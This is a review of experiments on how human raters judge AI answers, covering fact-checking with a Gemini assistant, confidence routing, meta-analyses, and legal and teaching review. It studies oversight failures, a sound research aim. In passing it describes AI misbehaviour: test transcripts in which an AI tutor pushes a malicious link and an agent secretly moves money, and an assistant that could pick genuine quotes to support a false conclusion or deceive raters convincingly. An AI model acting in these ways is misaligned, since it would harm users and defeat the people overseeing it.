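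Participants had some ability to tell the model's right guesses from its wrong ones. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave its guess by 4.5 when the guess was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong, so the conversation also made them more confident in its wrong guesses.

Catching contradictions may also be a poor test of whether a model is right. A model can contradict itself while defending a correct answer, and participants who noticed the contradiction may have rejected the answer. Recchia and colleagues examined only the conversations that ended well despite a wrong guess, so their analysis does not show how often the technique led people to give up a right answer. They add that the technique would fail against a model that deceives competently or whose claims are consistent but false, as in the question about leadership.

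### Opposing arguments and a bonus

Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they started chatting. The researchers hoped this would make people consider both answers, as in debate, an oversight method in which AI systems argue opposing sides. These participants moved less toward the model's guess and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much people improved. The researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong guesses, so it needs repeating.

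People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities. When a model is right 75% of the time, a person who confidently follows it will usually be right, and gets a better calibration score than someone who weighs both sides and remains unsure.

Telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference. They would earn it only if GPT-3.5, when told to imitate their way of questioning, became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on 72 similar questions. Their own answers did not affect the bonus, so the result provides little evidence about paying people directly for correct ratings, which helped people resist wrong advice in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave.

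Nobody earned the bonus, although one participant came very close, raising the model's score from 75% to 84.9%. This person held unusually long conversations that led the model to reconsider its first answer. Recchia and colleagues compare this to asking a model to reason step by step. The improvement came from the model correcting itself after more reasoning, which a person could prompt without being able to judge whether the final answer was right.

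### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the chat experiment could check the model's answers only against the model itself. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave participants internet access, more time and better pay. They paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 per question. Each freelancer answered 48 questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban over several weeks, following the same steps for each question.

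1. The participant estimated the probability of each of the two answers.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then revised their estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using any AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. For a translation about crying at a funeral, for instance, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of the Lojban word in each answer.

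The guidance did not help. Participants who received it scored 73% and those who did not scored 74%, both close to GPT-4's own 75%. The guidance was also poor at pointing out where GPT-4's errors might lie. Experts who reviewed it for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong judged that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Searching for information also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. They moved toward its answer when they read it, and after 20 minutes of searching they moved further, whether it was right or wrong. One participant who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Recchia and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs.

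Finding no contradiction is only weak evidence that an answer is right if the searcher would probably have missed an error anyway. Suppose a person is 75% sure of the AI's answer, and that a search turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Confidence should rise only to 78% if the search finds nothing, and fall to 43% if it finds a contradiction. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should drop slightly, to 71%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so many of them probably read too much into a search that found nothing. They may instead have trusted GPT-4 too little at first and come to rely on it when their own research led nowhere.

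The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong answers after doing research.

The researchers also asked ten people to answer the same questions with web searches but no AI. These ten averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the two main groups. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored below 60%. People who always copied GPT-4 would all score 75%, so the narrow spread in the main groups suggests that GPT-4's answers led most people to the same conclusions, right and wrong. The comparison is only suggestive, because the group without AI was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

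### Conversations and fixed answers

Some later evidence is more favourable to human judgment. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People scored 55.5% alone, and GPT-4o scored 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The other model, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 39% alone but still raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points.

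The model was weaker than the people using it, so copying its answers cannot explain gains this large, though Clara's rule could explain part of them. To look for another source of the gains, Riedl and Weidmann estimated performance on questions that the person and the model would each probably get wrong alone. They estimated that the pair did 4.6 points better on these questions than if the person had always used the answer of whichever of the two was more likely to be right.

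Riedl and Weidmann found no such benefit when they applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. The advice helped people only on questions the AI got right, and on every question it got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. A rater who receives a fixed verdict from an assistant is in the same position as these people, while a rater who can question the assistant is in the position of those in the newer experiment.

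However, the gain from conversation could arise without people judging what the model tells them. Riedl and Weidmann measured each model's ability by asking it the questions directly, but a model may give a better answer during a conversation, as GPT-3.5 did in 20 of the 72 conversations that Recchia and colleagues examined. Riedl and Weidmann count such an improvement as a joint achievement, which is reasonable if the aim is to get good answers. For oversight, it matters whether the person would have noticed if the conversation had produced a worse answer.

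The question topics may explain why these participants outscored their model and Recchia's did not. People can often work through a step in mathematics or physics themselves, but someone who has never seen Lojban has little to contribute.

Bowman's assistant dates from 2022, the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, and the models in Riedl and Weidmann's data from 2024, so the override rates in these experiments are poor estimates for a current assistant. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these and contradict themselves less often, so novices have fewer errors to catch and fewer signs that an answer is wrong. But many assistants now search the web and cite sources, which gives a rater more to check. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods and non-expert judges, and say that little can be inferred from their results about the prospects of scalable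 oversight in general.

Raters still miss many errors with more recent models. In one of their comparisons, Shi and colleagues showed people up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short justification. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, three-person panels were right 36.7% of the time without its suggestions, but only 20.6% of the time with them. The suggestions appeared in random order, and raters did not know which one the model ranked first, so they could not deliberately copy its top choice. Yet when that choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who picked from the list did worse than they would have by picking at random, choosing the right answer only 11% of the time on a test of spotting lies by AI systems and 16% on a test about values.

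## What happened when crowd workers fact-checked a chatbot with an AI assistant?

Raters who see a model's answers often repeat its mistakes, so a developer could hide the answers and show only the sources behind them. Jain and colleagues compared the two approaches in a study first posted in October 2025, in which crowd workers checked facts in a chatbot's replies. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers said the team chose fact-checking because people already find it hard and the right answer depends less on taste than when raters judge quality.

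### The sentences and the fact-checker

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In the paper's example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating counted as the correct answer.

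The crowd workers could search the web. They could also answer "unsupported" or "disputed", which the researchers counted as "inaccurate". "Can't confidently assess" counted as a wrong answer.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human-written demonstrations. It handled each sentence in five steps.

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
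3. It selects quotations, copied word for word from the search results.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

To measure the assistant's confidence, the team ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. If 24 of 33 runs end in "accurate", the rating is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.73. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two verdicts. The measure worked fairly well, since the AI was right more often when more of its runs agreed.

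### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

In the first wave of the study, 475 people rated the sentences without help. Their individual ratings were 75.1% accurate and their majority votes 80.6%, while the AI was 87.7% accurate.

The team then tried confidence routing, which *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls the dominant way of combining people and language models in labelling work. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's rating wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote everywhere else. Only 280 sentences, or 15%, went to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. The gain from routing is

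share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items),

which is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points. That brought the whole set to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones. But the gain does not depend on that exact value, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone.

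### Ten groups of raters

The assistant is worse than the raters at judging the 280 uncertain sentences, which makes them an odd place to offer AI help. A rater who always deferred to the assistant would score only 60.5%. But the assistant may still find useful sources even when its verdict is wrong.

For the second wave, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people, with nobody in more than one group. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's work.

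- **Search results:** the assistant's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** the quotations it had selected, always shown together with the search results.
- **Reasoning:** the separate claims, with an explanation of whether the evidence supports each one.
- **Verdict:** "accurate" or "inaccurate".
- **Confidence:** a percentage, also labelled low, medium or high.

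One group saw only the search results, and another also saw the evidence. Six groups saw combinations that included the reasoning, the verdict or the confidence. The last group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone who had the assistant read warnings that it could be wrong.

Only the version of the assistant that showed workers evidence alone raised their overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount, from 67.3% to 73.3%. The table compares this version with one that also showed the assistant's reasoning and verdict.

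| What raters saw | Assistant-right items | Assistant-wrong items | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy of 60.5%.) Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did 2.5 points better overall than unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did about 15 points better where the assistant was right and about 16 points worse where it was wrong.

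### Why evidence points to evaluation

Deference should help on assistant-right items and hurt on assistant-wrong ones. Suppose raters copy the verdict on a share *d* of the sentences and judge the rest as they would alone. If their unaided accuracy is *u*₁ on assistant-right items and *u*₀ on assistant-wrong items, then

accuracy when the assistant is right = *u*₁ + *d* × (1 − *u*₁)

accuracy when the assistant is wrong = (1 − *d*) × *u*₀.

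To improve from 71.3% to 79.3% on items the assistant got right just by copying it, raters would have to copy it on 28% of the sentences. Their accuracy on items the assistant got wrong would then fall from 61.5% to 44%. The raters who saw only search results and evidence scored 64.0% on those items, so copying does not explain their improvement. They could not see the assistant's verdict. They might sometimes have guessed it from one-sided quotations, but if they had often followed such guesses, they would have done worse on the items it got wrong.

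The group that saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict also saw the same evidence. If these raters had judged two thirds of the sentences as the evidence group did and copied the verdict on the rest, they would have scored 86% on sentences the assistant got right and 43% on those it got wrong. They actually scored 86% and about 45%. Other mixtures of behaviour could produce similar figures, but the match suggests that adding the reasoning and verdict to the evidence mainly made raters defer more to the assistant.

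Evidence could still do some harm on items the assistant got wrong. The rise from 61.5% to 64.0% was not statistically significant, and each group gave only about 470 ratings on these items, so the study could have missed a true loss of three or four points. A loss as large as the verdict group's is very unlikely.

The assistant's verdict seemed to mislead raters more when it came with other information. Raters who saw the verdict with the reasoning, or with only the confidence score, did significantly worse than unaided raters on items the assistant got wrong. Raters who saw the verdict alone also did worse, but not significantly. The difference between the aided groups may be due to chance.

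Search results alone made no measurable difference on either kind of item. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the results, but this group spent the longest on each sentence, which suggests that they read them. If so, the useful part of the assistant's work was picking a few relevant quotations out of a long list of results. Raters worked more slowly with any kind of help than without it.

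Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate the harm from wrong advice either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus of an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Unaided raters with this offer scored 67.1% on items the assistant got wrong, about six points more than unaided raters without it. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these items than those who worked unaided. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, payment and feedback also raised unaided accuracy but did not close the gap that wrong advice caused.

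### Similar experiments

An earlier experiment found the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to fact-check claims that other people had deliberately made hard to verify. Some workers saw only the claim, others saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw ChatGPT's explanation of whether those passages supported the claim. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims.

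| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with the passages (73%) as with the explanation (74%), so a developer who looked only at overall results would choose the explanation because it is faster. Common reasons people gave for their decisions were that ChatGPT sounded convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. Jain and colleagues tested evidence against a harder baseline. Their unaided raters could search the web, so the assistant's quotations had to improve on what people could find themselves.

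Explanations may not always increase deference. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowd workers an AI's verdict on eight claims, with two source documents they could click to open. People who saw no explanation accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 32% of those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance. All three groups accepted more than 70% of the right verdicts.

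Everyone in this experiment saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show what happens when a developer hides it. Participants who doubted a verdict also only had to ask for more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer. Explanations reduced checking. Among people without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

### Reaching 91.3%

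The second wave did not produce enough ratings per sentence for majority votes to help, so Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence version with 264 people from the whole pool. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual ratings were 75.1% accurate and majority votes were 84.5% accurate. When the system used these majority votes for the uncertain sentences, it was 91.3% accurate on the full set, compared with 89.3% when it used unaided raters' votes and 87.7% for the AI alone.

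The evidence probably doesn't account for all of the two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3%. The unaided votes came from the first wave, and the votes with evidence came from a later wave open to everyone who had already practised the task. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the high score.

The ten groups in the second wave are a fairer comparison because they worked over the same period. With their individual ratings, the routing formula gives an overall accuracy of 88.7% for unaided raters and 89.6% for raters with evidence. Evidence raised the raters' own accuracy by six points, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.9 points because they rated only one sentence in seven.

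Better human ratings could not improve this system much. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and its confidence was above the threshold on about 125 of those. The routed system keeps the AI's rating on all 125, so even perfect raters would raise its accuracy only to 93.5%. It reached 91.3%, and about three quarters of its remaining errors were on sentences it never sent to a person.

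Having people judge every sentence would not have fixed this. Even with assistance, raters who judged the whole set were less accurate than the AI, because the AI was so often right when it was confident.

### Practised raters

In a third wave, the team tested four versions on the full set of sentences, with about 470 raters each. The raters came from the same pool as before and had become better at the task. Without help, their individual ratings were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

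| Who rates the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still helped, but the assistant's evidence no longer made a measurable difference, possibly because practised raters had learned to find good sources themselves. Their unaided accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as raters had achieved with that evidence in the second wave.

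Showing the assistant's complete output, including its confidence, now lowered the accuracy of individual ratings on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% with no help to 70.0%. Ratings were also slightly less accurate with the version that left out the confidence score than with no help, but that difference could be due to chance.

Practised raters did not have to defer more often for this to happen, because deferring costs more when a person's own judgment is better. If a rater's own accuracy on these sentences is *u*, and they copy the assistant on a share *d* chosen without regard to whether it is right, their accuracy changes by

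*d* × (60.5% − *u*).

If a rater copied the assistant on a third of the sentences, accuracy would fall by about 2 points for someone who scores 67.3% alone and by about 4.5 points for someone who scores 74.1% alone. In the third wave, accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Separate scores for items the assistant got right and items it got wrong would show whether deference caused the drop, but the paper doesn't report them for this wave.

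The study also cannot show that practice caused the change, because Jain and colleagues did not randomly assign people to practise. Better raters may have been more likely to come back, and some people had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. In the third wave, people could take part in more than one version, so habits from one may have carried over to another.

Practising with an assistant does not always build skill either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news more accurately while an AI helped them, but they did not learn its methods and became worse at spotting fake items on their own. To find out what improves raters, researchers would have to randomly assign people to practise alone, practise with evidence or not practise at all.

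### Good quotations behind a wrong verdict

The 64.0% on items the assistant got wrong may include many sentences for which the assistant found a good source but misread it. For example, if it quotes a page with the right date for a treaty but accepts a sentence with the wrong date, a rater who sees only the quotation can easily get the answer right. Jain and colleagues did not separate such cases from the harder ones, where the quotations themselves were misleading.

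Hiding the verdict prevents raters from copying it, but they still depend on the assistant's choice of quotations. A rater who accepts a misleading selection without looking further still lets the assistant decide the answer. The assistant in this study had no incentive to mislead raters, and the software checked that every quotation was genuine. The results therefore provide little evidence about how raters would respond to an assistant that picks genuine quotations to support a false conclusion.

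The answer key is another source of doubt, as it was in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but fact-checkers probably make the most mistakes on the 280 uncertain sentences.

The models are also old. Routing helped because people were about 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low. With a current model, that gap might almost disappear, as Agarwal and colleagues estimated for their own task.

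Finally, the study tested only fact-checking, which is unusually suitable because a short quotation can often settle whether a factual sentence is true. Shi and colleagues call evidence without a verdict promising for other safety work, but they did not test it there. Routing may not transfer well either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that it added just 0.4 points, using a model that was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

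## Does the pattern hold for other tasks and for trained reviewers?

Many AI outputs are harder to judge than a factual sentence, and many reviewers have more training than crowd workers. Experiments with other tasks and reviewers help show whether the fact-checking results were typical.

### The average across experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which Riva and colleagues cite, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

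People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unaided people. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

People and AI together scored 0.46 higher than people alone when people were better at the task, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example of this from a study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

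| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. If this is right, a novice rater with a strong assistant is in the same position as the people who judged hotel reviews.

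*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how people advised by an AI can do worse than the AI alone. The advice was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Even if every override of wrong advice gave the right answer, they would have been right only about 64% of the time, less often than if they had always copied the advice.

In tasks where people chose between fixed options, humans and AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. In tasks where people created something, they scored 0.19 above, although that gain could be due to chance. Explanations, confidence scores and the type of participant made no significant difference. The experiments with doctors and those with crowd workers used different tasks, so the finding about participants does not show that training is useless.

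### Later reviews

Recchia and colleagues note that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain, which raised the possibility that the problem was fading as AI improved. A much larger review suggests that it was not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find experiments involving generative AI and extract the results, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

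The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers measured the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. AI raised people's scores most where it outperformed them, as would happen if they copied it. Crowd workers gained less than other participants. These comparisons between groups of experiments are exploratory, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step.

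*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians who used language models. The clinicians did not consistently outperform the model alone. Their documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI makes mistakes. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included groups who were told the correct answer after each item. When people received both explanations and this feedback, the human-AI combination scored 0.30 above the better of the human or the AI alone, but with explanations and no feedback it scored 0.31 below.

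The positive figure comes from only 24 comparisons and could be due to chance. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways. If feedback helps, it would be hard to provide in ordinary rating work, where nobody knows the right answers yet. A developer could still give raters feedback during training, on items that experts have already checked.

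### Two suggested answers

These reviews pool overall scores, which can't separate evaluation from deference. Xu and colleagues also compared items the AI got right with items it got wrong. Their 1,886 items went well beyond fact-checking, covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, comprehension of long texts and whether an AI system was deceiving someone. The raters were lay people from Prolific with experience evaluating AI. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025.

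Xu and colleagues dropped one set of questions because the model answered almost all of them correctly. On the remaining test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 49.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of items, a share that Shi and colleagues call the opportunity.

The researchers then offered help on the items where the model was least confident, 122 of which counted toward the results. Some raters saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the model split the question into parts for them to answer.

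| | 46 assistant-right items | 76 assistant-wrong items | All 122 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without this help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Raters with two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Raters who answered subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| The AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

With two suggestions, raters did slightly better than the AI. Almost all of the reliable improvement came from items the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. The 5.3-point rise on the other items could be due to chance.

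Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right. But these raters did not over-rely by Jain and colleagues' definition, because they did no worse than raters without suggestions on items the model got wrong. If they had copied the model's main answer on a random 31% of items, that would explain the 17.4-point gain, but their accuracy on items the model got wrong would have fallen to about 13%.

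The better result on those items is not clear evidence of judgment, though. The second suggestion could be right when the model's main answer was wrong, and raters who adopted a suggestion on those items were right 22% of the time. The model also wrote the suggestions separately from the answers used to sort the items, and could search the web while doing so, so raters may have seen the right answer listed first on some assistant-wrong items. The raters without suggestions could also get AI help, because the instructions let everyone use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

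In Shi and colleagues' study, a similar list of suggestions did lower three-person panels' accuracy on items the assistant got wrong. Xu and colleagues' finding of no harm may therefore not hold for other models and items.

Xu and colleagues also read the individual questions to find out when suggestions helped. On 24 items, a correct suggestion led the majority to the right answer, and 10 of these were about long stories. Raters with a suggested answer knew what to look for and could find the passage to check it. On 15 other items, both suggestions were wrong and misled a majority that would otherwise have been right. Some of these items were tedious, such as deeply nested logical expressions, and others were matters of taste, such as which cartoon caption was funnier. Raters seemed to accept the suggestion when checking it would have been hard work. They also tended to favour the first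 suggestion even when the second was right.

### Splitting a question into subtasks

In the subtask method, the model divided each question into about nine parts, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. Raters had to answer the parts where its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five. The model then combined its answers with theirs into a final answer.

Unlike the suggestions, this method did not favour items the assistant got right. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to raters not seeing the model's answers, but they also describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answer to each part. Another explanation is that raters never saw a proposed answer to the whole question, so they had no verdict to copy. The method also produced no measurable gain on either kind of item, so there was little benefit that could have been larger for one kind than the other.

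The average includes 17 yes-or-no questions about deception, all of which the method got wrong, though random guessing would get about half right. On the other 105 items, about 31% of final answers were right with subtasks, compared with 25% for raters without help and 30% for the AI alone.

For the deception items, raters had to say whether the AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor supposedly teaching gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split this conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 questions about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and sent none to a person. Neither set of questions covered whether the assistant was behaving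 suspiciously, so no one had the chance to answer that.

This failure is unfortunate because people had something to add on this kind of task. On the transcript set that included the gardening tutor, the majority vote of unassisted raters was 83.3% accurate, slightly above the model's 81.7%. The raters noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation toward a researcher's email address, while the model was better at noticing technical threats such as suspicious links.

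The method worked better when a question consisted of separate facts. On one set of 20 factual questions, majority accuracy was 55% with subtasks, 45% without help and 30% for the AI alone. Nearly half of the subtasks in that set went to people, who could look up each fact online. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%. Almost no subtasks went to people in that set, and the AI alone also scored 62.5%, so the gain came from the model rather than from human judgment.

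### Law students and debt cases

If someone who is sued does not respond, a court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the other side without a trial. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes reviewing each request for a default judgment in a debt case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

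They then built an assistant, based on GPT-4.1, that checks each case against seven legal requirements, such as whether the evidence supports the debtor's stated address. They tested it with 66 law students who were new to this work, randomly assigning them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student received 80 minutes of training, including practice cases, and then reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each.

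Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than students alone. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. The one-point advantage over the assistant alone could be due to chance.

Worledge and colleagues report that assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they give no overall percentage. The average scores also imply that the students rarely rejected a correct recommendation. When an assistant is right 93% of the time, a reviewer has to reject wrong recommendations at about 13 times the rate of correct ones to match its accuracy. The students did slightly better than that. If they caught between half and four fifths of the mistakes, they must have rejected only about 3% to 5% of the correct recommendations.

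The assistant made its recommendations easy to check. For each one, it quoted the relevant passages or tables, and software confirmed that the quotes appeared in the case file. A student could click a citation to open the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. The files averaged 55 pages, so finding a date of last payment could take much longer than confirming one. Most of the largest time savings were on requirements that required searching several pages for a specific fact. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help may be most useful where people can check an answer faster than they can produce one.

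However, citations can only confirm that a document contains the required evidence, so a student who doubts a recommendation of "not satisfied" may still have to search the whole file.

The students also over-relied on the assistant somewhat, as those without it tended to do slightly better on the recommendations it got wrong. Few cases had defects, so the results for catching them are uncertain. For example, students correctly rejected 82% of the cases with the most serious defects when they had the assistant and 73% when they did not, but there were only 11 such cases, so this is a difference of one case. The session lasted four hours, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep opening the citations after months of finding them correct.

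### Planted errors in scores for teaching videos

The *EduPanel* experiment tested how people with teaching experience use an AI judge to rate lessons, whose quality is partly a matter of opinion, unlike legal requirements, which have fairly definite answers. Its 12 raters watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and scored each on ten qualities from 1 to 5. In the second round, they saw the AI's score and reasons for every quality, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. They were told to verify the AI's scores and not copy them.

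The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the original. They analysed 26 of these planted errors, all of which a person could detect from the video alone. Raters disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught larger errors more often.

| Difference between the planted and original score | Share caught |
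|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Raters objected to false scores more than four times as often as to correct ones, so they were evaluating the AI's output to some extent. They still failed to object to more than half of the false scores, including almost half of those at the far end of the scale from the original score.

Raters seldom acted on their doubts or on the AI's good advice. They changed their own scores 17% of the time when the AI was correct and 21% of the time when they saw a planted error. Most kept the score they had already given, so failing to object to an error did not mean they had copied it.

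Agreement between the raters rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *EduPanel* presents this as evidence that the AI helped raters reach more consistent judgments. But raters who all move toward the same AI score will agree more even if that score is wrong, so the higher agreement could mislead a developer who trains a model on the ratings.

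On the scores the researchers had not altered, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The size of this improvement depends on the answer key. One researcher had set the correct scores after reading the raters' first scores, their discussion and the AI's comments. When the key was based only on the raters' first scores, the improvement shrank from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, using an AI-influenced key raised the model's score on some themes by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

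The key without AI also has a weakness, because it repeats any mistake that most raters made. One biology video placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, when it actually happens before meiosis begins. The AI detected the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The experiment also had no group that scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or a second look.

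### Expertise, ease of checking and the order of judging

| Evidence | Reviewers | What they could check | When they saw the AI's answer | What happened when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Crowd workers, students, doctors and others | Varied by task | Usually before the final decision | Pooled scores do not show this |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay raters with experience of evaluating AI | Web sources, stories or transcripts | Before answering | They adopted a suggestion 61% of the time |
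| Worledge and colleagues | Law students trained for the task | Quotations linked to the case file | Before answering | They caught most mistakes |
| *EduPanel* | People with teaching experience | The video | After giving their own score | They caught 44% of planted errors but rarely changed their scores |

These studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) provides a more direct test, because tutors and Prolific participants made the same decisions about tutoring. When the AI label was wrong, tutors chose a wrong answer 66.0% of the time and Prolific participants 75.5%. The groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, and wrong suggestions misled both. Inexperienced readers were also the easiest to mislead in the aneurysm study.

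Expertise therefore seems to offer some protection, but only when it covers the point being judged. The raters in *EduPanel* knew about teaching, but one of them said they lacked the subject knowledge to judge the explanation of meiosis. On that item, they were as much novices as any crowd worker. The law students had no experience of debt cases, but they could read a legal document and compare a date with the one in the file.

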